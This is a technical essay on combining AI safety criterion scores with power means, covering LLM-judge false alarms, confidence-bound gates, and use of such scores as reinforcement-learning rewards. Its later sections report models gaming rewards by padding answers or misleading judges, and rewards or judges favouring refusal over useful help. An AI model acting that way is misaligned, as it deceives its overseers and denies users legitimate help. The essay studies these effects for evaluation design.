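A safety score for a whole system has to summarise many answers as well as several criteria. The evaluator can average each criterion over all the answers and then combine the criteria, or combine the criteria within each answer and then average the results. The two orders can give different totals unless the power mean's exponent is 1.

Suppose that each of five equally weighted criteria scores 0 in 1% of answers and 1 in the rest, and that no answer fails more than one criterion. If the evaluator averages each criterion across answers first, every criterion scores 0.99, so the total is 0.99 under any exponent, even minus infinity. If the evaluator first combines the criteria within each answer, using an exponent of 0 or below, 5% of answers total 0 and the rest total 1, for an average of 0.95. With twenty such criteria, the first method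 would still give 0.99, while the second would give 0.80.

Now suppose all five failures occur in the same 1% of answers. Both orders give 0.99. Averaging each criterion first therefore gives the same score to a system that goes badly wrong in one answer out of a hundred and one that fails a criterion in five out of a hundred.

The gap is smaller for milder rules. At p = 0.5, an answer with one zero still totals 0.64, so averaging the answers' totals gives 0.98. For every exponent below 1, combining scores within each answer first gives a total no higher than averaging each criterion across answers first. This is because the power mean is then a concave function of the scores, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function of the averages. Above 1, the inequality reverses.

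If the criteria are combined within each answer before the answers are averaged, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another, but good answers can still make up for failed ones. For example, nineteen perfect answers and one that scores zero average 0.95. A system that is perfect in 99% of answers and fails completely in 1% scores 0.99, higher than a system that scores 0.98 on every criterion in every answer.

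An evaluator could also combine the answers using an exponent of 0 or below, but then one failed answer makes the system's total zero, and the result depends heavily on the size of the test. A system that fails independently in one answer per thousand has a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 answers, and less than a 1% chance in 5,000. Publishing the share of answers that fail and setting a limit on that share is more informative.

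The order of aggregation also depends on how the tests work. Many benchmarks test for only one kind of failure, so no answer has a score on every criterion, and the evaluator has to average the scores within each criterion before combining the criteria. A criterion then scores zero only if the system fails every item, which is so rare that one criterion will hardly ever bring the total to zero.

Emmerson and colleagues can still score strictly within items, because they give a model each item in several forms. They paraphrase it, change its tone, reframe the request, ask the model to reconsider its reply, and embed the request in a realistic work scenario. The dashboard's average view uses all the resulting scores. Its worst-case view averages only the lowest score from each item.

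| Model | Rewritten items | Work scenarios | Average view | Worst-case view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |

Across the 18 models, scores fall by between 14 and 37 points when a user switches to the worst-case view. Gemma, Qwen and Llama are almost level in the average view, but Llama trails the other two by more than 13 points in the worst case. The two middle columns don't show this gap. Averaging over items first and then taking the lower column would give Llama 72.3, about twice its worst-case score. Llama apparently fails on different items depending on the phrasing of the request.

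Part of the fall comes simply from taking the minimum over several forms. If a model handled each of five forms safely 90% of the time, independently, its average would be 90 and its worst-case score 59. Some rewritten items may also test something different from the original. A blind rater judged that 83% of a sample of 96 kept the original harm, and if any of the rest caused a low score, the minimum would reflect it. The judge's own errors have a similar effect, discussed in the next section. The size of the fall is therefore hard to interpret alone, but differences between models tested on the same items in the same forms are more informative.

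Above the item level, the pipeline goes back to averages. Google's models score 97.2 in the worst-case view on one benchmark of chemical and biological requests, but 24.6 on another made up of requests for help specific enough to be useful. Their category score is 60.9, which the dashboard displays as a B−. Mistral's models score 0.0 on the harder benchmark and 18.8 on the easier one, for a category score of 9.4. The nine companies' overall scores match plain averages of their four category scores.

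Replacing the final average with a geometric mean, which is stricter, would lower Anthropic's overall score from 73.5 to 73.0 and Mistral's from 17.9 to 15.9, and no company would lose more than about two points. The effect is small because earlier averaging has already smoothed out most of the individual failures before the category scores are combined. An evaluator who wants a strict score should therefore focus more on how single answers are treated than on the exponent in the final formula.

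In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and give letter grades for the domains in their field. The institute converts these grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight.

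Six of the nine companies get an F for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Only three get an F overall. Meta is one of the six, but better grades in other domains raise its overall grade to a D+ (1.32). Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a C+, but gets a D+ for existential safety. If a gate required at least a D− in every domain, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass.

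Averaging has some justification here, because the index compares companies and tracks them over time, and a rule that gave most of them zero would show little difference between them and little change. The domain grades also appear below the overall grade, so a reader can see the F. Within a domain, the institute sets no fixed weights, so a reviewer can treat a single failing as decisive. Reviewers cannot do this across domains, because the final average counts existential safety as a sixth of the total however badly a company does on it.

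## False alarms when any criterion can fail the whole

A false alarm happens when an evaluator fails an acceptable answer or system because of a mistake in measuring one criterion. Under a weighted sum, a mistaken zero lowers the total by at most that criterion's weight. Under a power mean with an exponent of 0 or below, it makes the whole total zero, so every criterion the evaluator adds is another chance for a false alarm.

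Take an answer that fully meets all n criteria, and let f be the chance that a judge wrongly gives it a zero on any one of them. If the errors are independent, the answer escapes a wrong zero on one criterion with probability 1 − f, and on all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one wrong zero is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

With twenty criteria and f = 2%, the judge fails 33% of flawless answers, although 98% of its separate verdicts on them are right.

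| Wrong zeros per criterion (f) | 5 criteria | 20 criteria | 50 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

An evaluator who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of sound answers needs a per-criterion false-alarm rate, f, below about 1% with five criteria and about 0.26% with twenty.

### Why most of the zeros can be wrong

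Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are truly bad, and the judge catches 95% of the bad ones, giving 19 true alarms. If the judge also wrongly fails sound answers 2% of the time on each of twenty criteria, and these errors are independent, the 980 sound answers produce about 326 false alarms. Only about one in eighteen zero scores is then a real failure. Halving the error rate to 1% still leaves about 178 false alarms. The rate must fall to about 0.1% before false alarms are as few as true ones.

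False alarms also make systems harder to compare. If every answer totals either 0 or 1, a flawless system averages 0.67 under this judge, and the system with 20 bad answers averages 0.655. The standard error of an average over 1,000 answers is about 0.015, so the test cannot reliably tell them apart.

### When errors fall on the same answers

The judge in this example gives an average of 0.4 wrong zeros per sound answer, or 392 in all, whether or not its errors are independent. Correlation changes only how many answers receive them. The number of false alarms could range from about 20, if the wrong zeros always came twenty to an answer, to 392, if no two fell on the same answer.

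Errors on different criteria are probably somewhat correlated, because one judge usually scores them all and its overall impression affects each score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve language models that scored essays on several traits. After allowing for real differences in quality, the scores that one judge gave on different traits had an average correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges. If wrong zeros on twenty safety criteria had the same average correlation, the chance of a false alarm would be about 12% instead of 33% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated events. That would mean about 117 false alarms in the example, still six times the number of true alarms.

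Under a halo effect, a judge's overall impression influences its score on each criterion. One misreading can then make an answer fail several criteria at once, which looks like convincing evidence of failure. A strict rule also works only if one low score stands out from the rest, and a judge with a good overall impression may raise that score.

### How far one error moves the total

Smaller errors also matter when the scores are graded. A power mean changes with a criterion score xᵢ at the rate wᵢ(M/xᵢ)^(1−p), as derived earlier for the rate of exchange. For system A, whose total at p = −1 is 0.207, the rate is 0.2 × (0.207/0.05)² = 3.4 for harm and 0.2 × (0.207/0.95)² = 0.0095 for each of the others. A small error in the harm score therefore changes the total about 360 times as much as an equal error in any other score.

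| Exponent | Effect of an error of 0.01 on harm | Effect of an error of 0.01 on another criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 0.034 | 0.0001 |
| −4 | 0.015 | almost 0 |
| −∞ | 0.010 | 0 |

The effect on harm is largest at a moderately negative exponent. It declines as the exponent becomes more negative because the power mean approaches the minimum, and an error in the lowest score changes the minimum by no more than the error itself.

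If A's harm score came from 100 prompts, its standard error would be about 0.02. Repeating the test could easily give 0.03 or 0.07, and the total at p = −1 would then be 0.13 or 0.27. The same error in the honesty score would change the total by about 0.0002. An evaluator using a strict exponent should therefore spend any remaining testing budget on the lowest score.

### Why more tests make a system look worse

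The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average. It can never exceed the estimate for the criterion that is truly lowest, and it falls below that estimate whenever noise pushes another criterion's estimate lower.

Suppose a system handles 90% of prompts correctly on each criterion, and the evaluator tests each criterion with 100 prompts. The true minimum is 0.90, but the observed minimum averages about 0.86 with five criteria and 0.84 with twenty. If the evaluator divides the 500 prompts used for five criteria among twenty instead, each criterion gets 25, and the observed minimum averages only 0.78. A developer who tests a system more widely therefore gets a worse score for the same behaviour, so minimums are comparable only between systems tested on the same criteria with the same number of prompts.

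Every power mean with an exponent below 1 has this downward bias, because it is a concave function of the scores. The bias is small when the exponent is not far below 1 and the scores are high. In the example with twenty criteria and 100 prompts each, the bias is about 0.001 at p = −1, compared with 0.06 for the minimum.

In the same way, a judge's errors lower a worst-case score such as the one on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of safe replies and each item had five forms, a perfectly safe model would score 98 in the average view and 90 in the worst case.

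### How reliable the judges are

A value of 2% for f is optimistic compared with published test results, although few tests report the rate directly. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with 20 to 49 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. To check such judges, pairs of experts graded three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, which gave 7,176 verdicts for comparison. *MoReBench* scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on the "met" and "not met" labels with equal weight. GPT-oss-120b, the judge chosen for the benchmark, scored 76.29%. The best judge tested, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, scored 77.46% at about eighty times the cost.

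The 76.29% figure is the lowest result across five groups of responses, chosen as a cautious estimate. It isn't a false-positive rate, and using it in the false-alarm formula requires knowing how the errors divide between the two labels. If the labels were equally common and the errors symmetrical, f would be about 24%, and a rule with twenty criteria would fail nearly every sound answer. MoReBench avoids this by using a weighted sum, in which a wrong verdict on one of 23 typical criteria moves the score by about 4% of its range.

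Two other benchmarks allow a direct calculation of both error rates. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) asked language models whether answers to difficult questions respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared their verdicts with human annotators' verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a safety judge on emails written by AI agents with access to stored memories. Two of the three judges in the table, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than today's best models.

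| Source | Judge | Sound answers flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raad and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 252 of 2,258 (11%) | 112 of 1,098 (10%) |
| Raad and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast, with four examples | 135 of 2,258 (6%) | 258 of 1,098 (23%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 of 678 (17%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |

About 80% of GPT-4o-mini's alarms were correct, but a third of the answers in that dataset were violations, because the questions were meant to provoke them. If 20 answers in 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would give 18 true alarms and 109 false ones, so 14% of the alarms would be correct. These figures are for a single overall verdict and don't include the extra false alarms that could come from judging twenty criteria separately.

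A judge's false-alarm rate f also varies by criterion. In the email audit, the judge wrongly reported a breach of confidentiality in 12% of the responses without one, but wrongly reported inappropriate language or tone in only 0.4%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then one minus the product of the terms (1 − fᵢ), and a single badly measured criterion can account for most of it. In about half of its disagreements with the human annotator, the judge treated ordinary professional work as a violation. In another fifth, it cited evidence that didn't exist. For example, it reported that one response leaked details about a patient named Thomas Davis, whom the response never mentioned.

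Verdicts on borderline answers depend heavily on the judge. Raad and colleagues collected 711 answers that humans had labelled partially aligned and made each judge choose between aligned and misaligned. GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of them misaligned, while Fanar, a Qatari model, labelled 9% misaligned under the same prompt. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar split over advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, and the other five judges mostly disagreed. If failing the safety criterion brought the total to zero, most of those responses would score zero under one judge and few would under another.

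High raw agreement can hide this kind of unreliability. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the same responses into five other languages, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. But nearly all its verdicts were "safe", and the rare "unsafe" ones, which decide the total under a strict rule, seldom recurred. Its agreement corrected for chance was therefore only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

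Some results are more favourable. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found that its judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of possible violations, while the raters agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on a sample of 80 examples. Such judges are a reasonable substitute for human raters, but people who disagree on one case in nine would also produce many false alarms if failing any one of twenty criteria failed the whole.

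Measured false-positive rates can also be higher than the true rates when the human labels cover less than the judge was asked to check. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers based on supplied passages and reviewed 25 apparent false positives by hand. None was a clear false alarm, and in 22 of them the judge had found a real error that the labels did not cover.

Better judges won't fix a faulty criterion. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that 44% of MoReBench's human-written rubrics break the benchmark's own rule on generality, and that rewriting them raised model scores by an average of 18.4 points. More general criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores don't prove that the new wording is better. But a system can evidently fail many criteria under one wording and pass them under another, and when one failure can bring the total to zero,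 each of those results could decide the total.

### Remedies and the failures they miss

A simple precaution is to ask the judge twice and record a zero only if both verdicts are failures. If the errors were independent, f would fall from 2% to 0.04%, and false alarms from 326 to about 8. The judge would catch 18 bad answers instead of 19. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same choice for repeated automated checks, where counting a flag from either run catches more violations and requiring both runs to agree reduces false positives.

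It is a poor assumption that a model's errors are independent when it repeats a verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. If each verdict has a chance f of being wrong and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is f² + ρf(1 − f). At ρ = 0.7, that chance is 1.4%, and 243 of the 326 false alarms remain.

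Judges from different companies share fewer errors, but still many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

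If the correlation between judges is 0.391, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Kohli's task did not involve safety, so the exact correlation may not carry over to safety scoring.

Sending doubtful cases to a second model has the same limitation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. They gave the cases Jev got wrong most confidently to three recent language models, which repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to such a language model never raised accuracy by more than 2.7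 percentage points over the best single judge.

Human review of every zero is more effective, and Lonkar gives a rule for when it is worth the expense. Let q be the chance that a verdict is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the verdict is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the verdict costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review pays when

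q < 1 − r − c/L

In the running example, a zero has a q of 5.5%, so with r = 5% reviewing it is worthwhile unless the review costs nearly as much as the error. A pass has a q of 99.8%, and at the same r no pass is worth reviewing. Reviewing the 345 zeros would therefore leave about 16 false alarms and 18 true ones, but it would not find the bad answer that the judge passed. To learn how many failures the judge misses, the evaluator still has to review a sample of passes. Reviewers should also read the whole record. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of automated grading for data analysis, advises inspecting the full transcript when a short excerpt appears to show a false positive.

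An evaluator can also require stronger evidence for a failure, such as a quotation of the offending words. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the answer, which would have cleared the response about Thomas Davis. This check doesn't work for omissions, such as a missing warning, because there are no words to quote. A judge that flags failures less readily also misses more real ones. In the human rights data, Grok flagged about half as many sound answers as GPT-4o-mini but missed more than twice as many violations.

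Letting fewer criteria bring the total to zero also reduces false alarms. Only 7.87% of MoReBench's criteria, about two per dilemma, concern harmful or illegal advice. If only those could bring the total to zero, the chance of a false alarm at f = 2% would be 4%, compared with 37% if all 23 could. However, a serious failure on any other criterion would no longer bring the total to zero.

| Rule, per 1,000 answers | False alarms | Real failures caught, of 20 |
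|---|---|---|
| One verdict on each of 20 criteria | 326 | 19 |
| Two verdicts must agree, independent errors | 8 | 18 |
| Two verdicts must agree, correlation 0.39 | 147 | 18 |
| Two verdicts must agree, correlation 0.7 | 243 | 19 |
| Human review of every zero, 5% reviewer error | 16 | 18 |
| Gates on two criteria only | 39 | at most 19 |

A milder exponent reduces the penalty for every zero, whether or not the zero is correct. If an answer scores zero on one of twenty criteria and is perfect on the rest, its total at p = 0.5 is 0.90. That penalty is tolerable if the zero is a false alarm, but far too small if the answer gives dangerous advice.

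### Gates on confidence bounds, then ranking

For a whole system, the evaluator can put a gate on each criterion's failure rate. Lonkar proposes comparing the highest tolerable rate with an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, instead of the observed rate, to keep a system from passing a small test by luck.

The bound is well above zero even when the test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is U, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − U)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of U that makes this chance 5%:

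U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, a system with no failures on 300 prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 prompts without a failure. Likewise, after the review of 25 apparent false positives in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the rate of genuine false alarms among such cases could still be as high as 12%.

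Lonkar cautions that if the evaluator wants 95% confidence in twenty gates together, a simple correction allows each gate a twentieth of the 5% risk, which roughly doubles the bound after zero failures to 6/n. Lonkar also cautions that the trials have to be independent, because ten rewordings of one prompt provide less evidence than ten different prompts.

These gates rarely pass a bad system, but they reject many good ones. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the example, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 prompts without a failure. The evaluator could reverse the burden of proof and reject a system only when a *lower* confidence bound exceeds the limit, but that would pass more bad systems, and only a larger test reduces both errors. With a limit of 1% and 100 prompts, this rule takes at least four failures to reject a system, so one that fails on 3%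 of prompts would pass 65% of the time.

The bound doesn't allow for a judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of sound answers, even a perfect system shows a failure rate of about 2% and can't pass a gate set at 1%. When the judge catches a share s of real failures, the true rate can be estimated as

(observed rate − f)/(s − f)

With s = 95% and f = 2%, an observed rate of 3.86% implies a true rate of 2.0%. If f is really 3%, the same observed rate implies a true rate of only 0.9%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of f, which requires answers whose correct verdicts are known. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using such answers to report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each checklist item.

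If an evaluator ranks all the systems by a total with a strict exponent before applying the gates, small errors in the lowest scores can decide the order. Applying the gates first limits this effect. If they remove every system with a criterion score below 0.50, the remaining scores lie between 0.50 and 1. At p = −1, an error on one criterion can then move the total at most four times as much as the same error on another of equal weight, compared with 360 times for A.

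## What happens when a system is trained on the score

Developers can also use a safety score as the *reward* in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An aggregation rule that works well as a test may work badly as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the total, including unwanted behaviour.

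### What each exponent rewards

Suppose a fixed amount of training can raise either system A's honesty score from 0.95 to 0.97 or its harm score from 0.05 to 0.055. The table shows how much each choice adds to A's total.

| Exponent | Honesty up by 0.02 | Harm score up by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 |
| 0 | 0.0022 | 0.0101 |
| −1 | 0.0002 | 0.0168 |
| −∞ | 0 | 0.0050 |

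With equal weights, a weighted sum rewards the easiest improvement, so the training goes into honesty. Under a power mean with exponent p, a small gain in the harm score raises the total 19^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain in honesty, but takes four times the effort. Improving the harm score therefore becomes the better choice when 19^(1−p) exceeds 4, which happens at exponents below about 0.53. Negative exponents still reward honesty slightly, but the minimum doesn't.

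The judge's scale also affects which improvement raises the score most. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains even when the judge correctly separates met from unmet. For example, a judge might score one criterion 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and another 0.6 when met and 0.4 when unmet. Meeting the first then adds four times as much to a weighted sum as meeting the second. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so the first gain is about 5.4 times the second on a logarithmic scale.

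### The flat region around zero

The next table shows what annihilation means for a system that starts with two zeros.

| Scores on five criteria | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, floor of 0.01 | Harmonic mean, floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on all five | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 on three, 0 on two | 0.57 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 on three, 0.50 on one, 0 on one | 0.67 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.048 |
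| 0.95 on three, 0.50 on two | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The first three rows all have a geometric mean of zero. Raising only one of the two zeros to 0.50 doesn't change it, and neither does ruining the three good scores. The mean rises only when both zeros are raised.

This matters in practice because of how developers often train language models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give the formula for a response's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training encourages it:

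advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If every response in a group has the same reward, all the differences from the group's mean reward are zero, so the group provides no training signal.

Suppose a model always meets three of five pass-or-fail criteria and meets each of the other two in 10% of responses, independently. Only 1% of responses meet all five. If each group has eight responses, an all-or-nothing reward gives every response zero in 92% of groups. A weighted sum gives every response the same reward in only about 19% of groups, because a response that meets four criteria scores higher than one that meets three.

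### Soft maximin and agents that stop acting

Researchers encountered these problems in small simulated worlds before they trained language models on checklists. One early method first raises a safety objective to a threshold and then maximises performance. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports that agents using this method sometimes stopped taking useful actions during learning, when the risk of crossing the safety threshold was too high.

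Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with smooth functions that weigh losses more heavily than gains. Their approach is a *soft maximin*, meaning that it gives priority to the worst-off objective without ignoring the others. Each objective has a value x that can be positive or negative, and the agent maximises the sum or average of f(x) over all objectives. Their most successful function, SFELLA, is

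f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A fall from 0 to −2 on one objective lowers the total by 6.4, and another objective would have to rise from 0 to about 594 to offset it. A related function, ELA, uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses, so raising one objective from 0 can never add more than 1 to the total. That is too little to offset another objective's fall from 0 to below −0.69. Neither function has annihilation, where a zero on one objective makes the total zero, so an agent can still earn reward on one objective while doing badly on another.

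On four tasks in small grid worlds, SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on three and reached the same optimal performance after learning. Its performance also held up somewhat better when the scale of an objective changed. In a separate foraging task with an added resource that never ran out, SFELLA collected more of that resource than an earlier exponential method, with little loss of the original one. These results support using a smooth function during learning, but the environments were far simpler than those a language model faces.

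### When a weighted sum sacrifices a criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most direct comparison of aggregation rules in training language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer medical questions. One language model judged the answers against a checklist during training, and another graded the results. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt, and the researchers ran each main experiment with three random seeds.

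The researchers measured *coverage*, the score on checklists like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria that they kept out of training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
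| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

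The researchers saw this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the rewards by about one point, so of these two changes, only the 7.3-point gain is larger than the noise. Putting the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups removed the reward for merely naming an item.

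When criteria are scored 0 or 1, every power mean with an exponent of 0 or below gives 1 if all the criteria hold and 0 otherwise. The grouping experiment therefore tests letting one failed criterion bring its group's score to zero, but not any particular exponent. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the weighted sum. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the researchers don't claim that a hard veto is better.

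The flat region appeared when all the criteria were in a single all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response then received the same reward. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria, but appropriateness was the same, so the flat region seems to have slowed learning without stopping it.

No grouping brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to compensation between groups, because the reward still adds the groups' scores together and extra material still raises the total. That explanation fits poorly with the single-group result, since appropriateness is no higher there even though no other group can compensate. Part of the loss probably comes from gaps in the criteria, such as the lack of a penalty for unrequested material.

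The effect also depends on the subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Another way to limit compensation is to record which criteria depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each checklist and adjusts the criterion scores before adding them up. Someone has to supply the graph, whereas grouping only requires deciding which criteria belong together.

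### Vetoes in other training rewards

In tasks with a checkable answer, developers often make the credit for everything else depend on whether the answer is correct. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, gives a wrong answer at most 0.10, for correct formatting, no matter how good the intermediate steps are. A correct, well-formatted answer gets at least 0.35, and good intermediate steps can raise this to about 1.21.

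*VeriGate* (2026) compared its gated reward with a version that always used a weighted combination of outcome and step rewards, and found the weighted combination less effective. The test concerned reasoning accuracy, where a wrong final answer is an obvious failure.

Yu and colleagues use a stricter veto. Their reward is a weighted sum that drops to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model that reads images and compared it with models rewarded only for correct final answers. On three training sets, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. But the checklists, the rescaling of scores and the veto all changed together, so the gains cannot be credited to the veto alone.

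### Refusal as the safest answer

If every criterion concerns safety, a bare refusal can score 1 on all of them. Its total is then 1 under every power mean, which is higher than the total for a useful answer that scores 0.95 on each criterion. Changing the exponent doesn't help, because the checklist has no criterion that a refusal fails.

If helpfulness is added as a sixth criterion and all six have equal weight, a refusal that scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on the rest still gets 0.83 under a weighted sum, more than an answer that scores 0.80 on everything. A power mean with an exponent of 0 or below gives the refusal 0. This can discourage needless refusals, but it also gives 0 to a refusal that is the correct response.

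OpenAI's safe-completion training deals with this by changing what counts as helpful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reward each response with

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which makes its total 0. A refusal can get a high helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives, so training can reward the model even when it cannot safely do what the user asked.

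The product ranks responses in the same order as an equally weighted geometric mean. A response with full helpfulness and a borderline safety score of 0.7 therefore scores higher than a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two otherwise matched models, one with that method and one to refuse unsafe requests. Human reviewers compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. On malicious prompts, an automated grader rated the safe-completion model's helpfulness more than one point higher than the refusal model's on a four-point scale.

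This shows that a multiplicative reward need not produce a model that refuses everything. The comparison was with refusal training rather than an additive reward, so it doesn't show that multiplication works better than addition. The broader definition of helpfulness may have mattered more than the formula.

Judge errors can make refusing more rewarding than answering again. If a useful answer has a 33% chance of wrongly scoring zero, as in the earlier example with twenty criteria, its expected reward is at most 0.67. A polite refusal that scores 0.70 on helpfulness and never wrongly scores zero would receive a higher reward.

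### Improving the measurement instead of the behaviour

A strict rule gives a large reward for raising the lowest score. If A's harm score rises from 0.05 to 0.10, its total at p = −1 goes from 0.21 to 0.35, while the weighted sum goes from 0.77 to 0.78. The total rises just as much if the model has only learned to mislead the judge.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula that shows when faking a criterion earns the most reward. In an all-or-nothing group, the reward for making one criterion more likely to hold is proportional to the chance that all the others hold, if the criteria are independent. For example, in a group of four equally weighted criteria, if each of the other three holds 90% of the time, improving the fourth earns 0.729 of the group's weight per unit of probability, compared with 0.25 under a weighted sum. If each holds only 10% of the time, it earns 0.001. An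 all-or-nothing group therefore rewards faking a criterion far more in a nearly complete answer than in a poor one.

Judges can be fooled often enough that it could affect what a system learns. Yu and colleagues tested their reward model on responses built to deserve no credit. It wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of adversarial responses and 11.5% of responses that never stated a final answer, although its accuracy on ordinary responses was 95.0%. Without the programs that check extracted answers against known ones, the rates rose to 21.2% and 15.1%. A model that meets a criterion in 5% of its responses could earn credit more often by producing responses like these.

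Training on a weighted sum has the same weakness. In the medical experiment, before training, a judge from the family used in training passed the model's answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where the independent judge failed them. After training, it passed them on nearly half. So training exploits weak measurements under either kind of rule, but a strict rule changes which measurement raises the score most when exploited.

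### When the worst criterion keeps changing

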